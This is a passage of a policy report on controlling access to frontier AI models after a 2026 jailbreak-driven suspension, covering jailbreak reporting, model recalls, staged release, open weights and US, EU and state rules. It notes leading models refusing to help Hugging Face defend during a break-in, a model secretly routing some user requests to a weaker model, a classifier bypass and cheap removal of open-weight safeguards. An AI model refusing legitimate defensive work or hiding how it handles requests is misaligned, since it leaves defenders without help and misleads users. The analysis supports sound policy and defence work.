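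*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) had already called for a similar centre to pass reports to everyone affected. The proposed centre is modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has passed on reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT's existing process. The tool works only if AI companies choose to respond.

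A clearing house would be an attractive target for thieves because it would hold working jailbreaks for many models. Secrets can also leak when several organisations share them before a release, as the PHP emergency showed. Still, some researchers now have to choose between permanent silence and posting a dangerous technique on social media, and a clearing house would give them a better option.

The main change since August is a proposal for grading jailbreaks. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, put forward a scale that rates them by the capability they give, their scope and how easy they are to use, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). The scale resembles the standard scoring system for software flaws. The Forum already had an arrangement for sharing threat information among its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and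 OpenAI.

If all six adopted the scale, they would be less likely to give the same jailbreak very different grades. SpaceXAI isn't a member, however. The scale also doesn't provide a place to report jailbreaks or change what researchers may say about their reports afterwards.

### Recalling a hosted model

Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly. Less than five hours after receiving the order, the company had withdrawn the model from a service that it said reached hundreds of millions of people. Microsoft couldn't do the same with WizardLM 2 because people had already downloaded the weights.

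It is much harder to say whether the withdrawal prevented any harm. Nobody has published evidence of an attack that used Amazon's technique, and nobody knows what would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed online while Anthropic retrained the classifier. Kimi K2.7, which SC Media describes as open-source, could also find the same flaws, so recalling Fable 5 could not have kept them from a determined attacker. If the bypass had been a universal jailbreak of a model that no other model could match, the benefits of the same decision might have clearly outweighed its drawbacks. The June case is not enough to establish how often a recall would be justified.

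The withdrawal also took a tool away from defenders. American partners went without Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. That was roughly a tenth of their head start on people using downloaded models, since the first open-weight model known to match Mythos 5 at hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro, appeared about five months after Mythos 5's release. Ordinary users lost access to Fable 5, which hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using, according to Al Carns, a British member of parliament.

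Less drastic measures might have been possible. Anthropic could have temporarily sent more kinds of security requests to Opus 4.8 and kept Fable 5 available for everything else. If it had known its users' nationalities, it could have followed the order without cutting off Americans. That would have required checking the identities of a very large number of people, and would still have left foreign hospitals without the model.

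The case is also unusual because Anthropic is an American company that obeyed the order the same evening, and because it had been in a public dispute with the administration for months over military use of its models. The government couldn't have relied on the same cooperation from a developer in China. A company on better terms with officials might have settled the matter by telephone, and the public might never have heard about it.

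The order could help or hinder future reporting of bypasses. Developers may now respond faster to a jailbreak because they know the government can shut down their models. But Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make companies less open with the government. A researcher who wants a flaw fixed may also hesitate to report it if the result could be a worldwide shutdown.

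Foreign governments drew a different lesson from the suspension. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. An open-weight model is an obvious alternative for customers with that worry, because neither its developer nor the US government can switch it off when it runs on the customer's own computers. A future recall would affect fewer customers if more of them made that choice.

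## Restrict, delay or adapt: the policy positions

For almost three weeks in June 2026, American officials decided whether anyone could use Claude Fable 5. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether anyone should have that power and about what restricting access achieves. Some want to keep the most dangerous capabilities closed for as long as possible. Others want developers to release them in stages and use the delay to make repairs. A third group expects the capabilities to spread anyway and wants to focus on defences.

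### Keeping the most dangerous capabilities closed

Developers can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, which is a good reason to wait while nobody is sure how dangerous the model is. If it turns out to be harmless, they can still publish the weights later. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish weights only when they have credible evidence that they can reduce the risks. At present, a company can publish a model after very little testing, even if another company would consider it too dangerous.

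Toh and Jain would sort AI systems into three tiers. Developers would deliberately keep systems in the learning tier weak, and anyone could download them. Researchers and businesses would register to use the exploration tier, with stricter checks for more capable systems. Only vetted organisations could use the frontier tier, mostly through servers that record how they use it. An independent body would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating would decide the tier, so a mathematics tutor that could also find zero-day vulnerabilities would belong in the frontier tier.

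Getting every capable developer to comply would be difficult. Toh and Jain suggest an international body modelled on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Companies follow those standards because their products wouldn't otherwise work with everyone else's. A developer that ignored an access tier would still have a working product and might even gain customers. Attackers can use whichever downloadable model is best, so one company's restraint helps only until another publishes an equivalent model. For hacking capabilities, that has taken about four to seven months.

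Supporters of restriction can reply that a few months are still useful, and that their case is stronger for pathogens. Defences against a new virus are poor, and developers can remove much of the specialist knowledge from a model before publishing it.

### Where restricted users go

Restriction may also push people towards suppliers with weaker safeguards. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if governments limit access without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and models on their own machines, where nobody can monitor them. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. In a survey of cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned.

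These figures show that people evade restrictions, but they leave out everyone who complied, so they can't show whether restrictions increase the total risk. Gomes also expects monitored cloud services with subsidised access to keep more users within reach of auditors, so the argument is mainly against restriction without an alternative.

Some countries are already building on Chinese models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* cites Singapore's national AI programme, which uses Alibaba's Qwen, and forecasts that unpredictable American restrictions will encourage other countries to do the same. American firms may also choose Chinese open-weight models for their capability, lower cost and greater customisation, as the chairmen of two congressional committees acknowledged in a letter to the delivery company DoorDash (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use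 of Chinese AI*, 2026). This trend began before the Fable 5 suspension, since the committees started investigating it in April, two months earlier.

### Releasing in stages

With staged release, developers accept that a capability will spread but try to control who gets it first. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development so that work on reducing risks could keep up, and said the industry would then have to "make wise use of the time we gain" (Amodei, 2026). The best evidence that this can work is that Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox months before anyone could download a model as good as Mythos Preview.

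According to RUSI, staged release also lets a developer vet experts, give some of them a version without safeguards and control the environment in which they use it. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) opposes restriction as a long-term policy but accepts that a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos Preview.

The weakness of this position is that defenders may waste the delay. Anthropic's count of Glasswing discoveries doesn't show how many flaws the partners fixed. A small hospital is also unlikely to be an early partner, and might not have the staff to use the model if it were. It can still benefit when its software suppliers get early access, if it installs their updates.

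A staged release can also give defenders less time than they expected, as happened when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Anyone planning to use a delay therefore has to make the most urgent repairs first.

### Accepting spread and strengthening defences

The first argument for openness is that outsiders can check the models independently. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it without asking Z.ai for permission. Researchers who test closed models depend on the developer for access, and RUSI reports that some don't understand what kind of access they have received. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate access", but the code doesn't define the term.

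Open weights also give their users more control. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company, and no foreign government can switch the model off. Open-weight models were much cheaper to use in AISI's hacking tests, so using one could let a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program afford many more security checks.

Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during a break-in after leading American models refused to help, which shows that safeguards can hinder defenders. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web. A verified-access programme might have solved the problem if Hugging Face had enrolled beforehand. But organisations can't always know in advance what help they will need, and they can use a downloaded model in an emergency without anyone's approval.

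Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated. He says that hospitals can't adapt as fast as a ransomware group, which can change tactics in a week. Hugging Face also has unusually good technical staff, so its success is weak evidence about what an ordinary hospital could do.

Attackers have already used open-weight models. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, using an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). This case is more informative than a laboratory test, but it doesn't show whether the attacker would have failed without the model. Keeping models hosted hasn't prevented such attacks either. According to RUSI, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercial model in 2025 to automate most of an operation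 against about 30 targets.

Because defenders are slow, the Stimson Center wants more spending on patching and on systems that can withstand an attack. It worries that access restrictions take money and political attention away from this work. Restrictions may compete for officials' attention, but it isn't clear that they compete for much money. Anthropic, for example, restricted Mythos Preview and paid for defensive work in the same programme. The Stimson Center's argument is about hacking, and it offers no comparable remedy for a new pathogen.

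### Objections to gatekeepers

Someone has to decide the exceptions to any restriction. The Stimson Center warns that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI could end up deciding who gets the best AI and which questions it answers. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the model sent requests that looked like distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8 without telling the user. Researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the release. Public complaint led to this change, but only because people found out about the hidden switch.

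The Stimson Center argues that government officials could use model reviews and export controls not only to protect the public but also to punish companies that disagree with them, as Anthropic did over military use. If the evidence and criteria are secret, people outside the government can't easily tell which is happening.

RUSI also objects that these restrictions exclude foreign users. On the day Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to more foreign organisations, the White House announced a plan for the US government to see new models before any other partner. Ten days later, the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 barred all foreign nationals. A British hospital and an American hospital may run the same software, so shutting out foreign defenders leaves known flaws unfixed in places where Americans travel, trade and store data.

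Investors and executives mostly complained about unpredictability. David Sacks, who had criticised Anthropic over Fable 5, objected when the White House also asked OpenAI to delay a model. He said the president's plan for winning the AI race was to support innovation, and added, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said it was hard to build a business around "a moving target".

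RUSI doesn't object to tiers, but it wants published criteria and a way for people to appeal if they are excluded. That would address much of the complaint about unpredictability and some of the complaint about power. There is a case for keeping the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. But officials could still publish who makes the decision, what level of danger justifies a restriction and how a company can challenge it.

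### What the US government can do

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, asks developers to cooperate voluntarily. It tells agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order says this part does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

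An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. Even 30 days could do harm if the other partners would have used that time for repairs. In the earlier example, 10,000 hospitals fix half of their remaining vulnerable systems every two months. If attackers catch up after four months, 2,500 hospitals are still exposed, or about 3,500 if the repairs start a month late. The review does less harm if it happens while the developer is still testing the model, or if the government uses the time to find flaws itself.

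The order also directed officials to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Officials were to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defence. The Stimson Center points out that the administration had proposed cutting $700 million in 2027 from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has a large part in this work.

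The order doesn't mention open-weight models. In August, officials showed AI companies a framework for the review that followed. It covers only closed models and says that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework also limits which employees can use a model during the review and requires secure storage and detailed access records. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the companies they were considering adding open-weight models. Officials still hadn't published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

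The review therefore does not cover models that nobody can recall once they are released, and it tests for hacking but not for help with pathogens, where the case for restriction is strongest. CAISI's separate voluntary tests partly fill the second gap. Every major American developer takes part, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by the spring, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*.

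It is doubtful that these arrangements are fully voluntary. In late June, before the framework existed, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6. Gao (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, that OpenAI at first limited the model to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. Five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its standards and work with Congress on public rules.

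### European and state rules

The EU's AI Act lets its AI Office demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and appoint independent experts to help. A voluntary code of practice advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt safety measures before releasing them. Because developers can't monitor downloaded copies, the code encourages those who publish weights to concentrate on safeguards, documentation and warnings beforehand.

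The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties for its developer. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took little more than half as many, so it would fall below the threshold unless regulators classified it on other grounds. As training gets more efficient, a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models. Gomes also notes that somebody who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and that removing safeguards needs so little computing that it probably doesn't count as significant.

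American states have concentrated on making large developers disclose more. Since January 2026, California has required them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require safety frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours, from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws should make it harder for a company to hide weak safeguards or a theft of model weights, but a smaller developer can publish a capable model while staying below New York's revenue threshold.

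Congress may override some of these state laws. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft that would do so temporarily. OpenAI wants one national standard to replace the state laws, while Anthropic would accept that only if the national standard were at least as strong.

### Congress and Chinese open-weight models

On November 20, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It compares these models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace such equipment. The chairmen think the models will be even harder to remove, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

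The report makes 12 recommendations, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want companies to list the AI models in their products. They want the government to test Chinese models systematically and support American open-weight alternatives. Other proposals would penalise developers who distil American models without permission.

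A list of the models in a product would be useful whatever happens to the rest of the plan. If researchers found a hidden weakness in a popular Chinese model, a hospital would need to know which of its programs used it. But a ban on use by federal contractors wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading the same model.

Supporting American open-weight models conflicts with the argument for restriction. These models would give companies an alternative to Chinese suppliers, but if they were good enough to compete, attackers could download them too. The chairmen warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars. An American model would need better protection, such as filtered training data, to avoid the same problem.

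### Anthropic's pause

On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and to make the model follow its developers' intentions more reliably. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

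The public can't jailbreak or distil a model it can't use, so the pause protects a new model better than a classifier would. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But that short gap also limits what the pause can achieve, since a rival could release an equivalent model while Anthropic was still improving its filters. Amodei wants a law that would require risk assessments and outside audits and control the pace of development, which could stop American rivals from taking advantage of one company's caution.

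The pause also gives critics of gatekeeping a new concern, because a long one could widen the gap between what Anthropic can do and what everyone else can do. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop better ones. After that, its researchers could benefit from a model that customers can't use.

The table shows how far each measure reaches the main ways of losing control of a capability.

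| Measure | Bypass of safeguards | Copying or distillation | Independent development |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary review | Yes, for closed models whose developers take part | Partly, through secure storage during the review | No, for foreign and open-weight developers |
| Staged release of GPT-5.6 | Yes, while few people have access | Partly: fewer users can distil the model | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, through evaluations and safeguards before release | Partly, but no rule can retrieve downloaded copies | Partly: some capable models fall below the threshold |
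| State laws | Indirectly, through disclosure and audits | Indirectly, through incident reports | Only for developers the laws cover |
| House chairmen's proposals | Little effect | Partly, through penalties for distillation | No, though they would limit some lawful use |
| Anthropic's pause | Yes, for its unreleased models | Partly: the public can't distil them, and the training delay gives time to secure weights | No |

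### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better measurement could settle some of these disputes. Staged release has to produce repairs very quickly if open-weight models stay only four months behind in hacking, but it becomes much more attractive if they fall ten months behind. Papadatos and Delangue disagree mostly about how fast defenders can act. Glasswing's partners could help resolve this by publishing how many flaws they have fixed and how many of their customers have installed the fixes. Researchers could also check whether restrictions push users towards Chinese models by comparing customers who lost access in June with similar ones who didn't.

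Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same measurements. Suppose two officials agree that publishing a biology model would help thousands of laboratories and has a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to a pandemic. One might publish it and the other might refuse, because they disagree about how much risk to impose on people who never consented. The official who refused might accept the same odds of harm from a hacking model, since victims can usually restore a computer system.

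People who agree on exactly how long others will take to catch up could also disagree about who should hold power. The Stimson Center would still have reason to object to a few companies controlling the best models even if every safeguard worked perfectly. Someone who fears criminals more than officials might accept that concentration, while a foreign government whose hospitals have lost access overnight might prefer a model with weaker safeguards that it can run itself.
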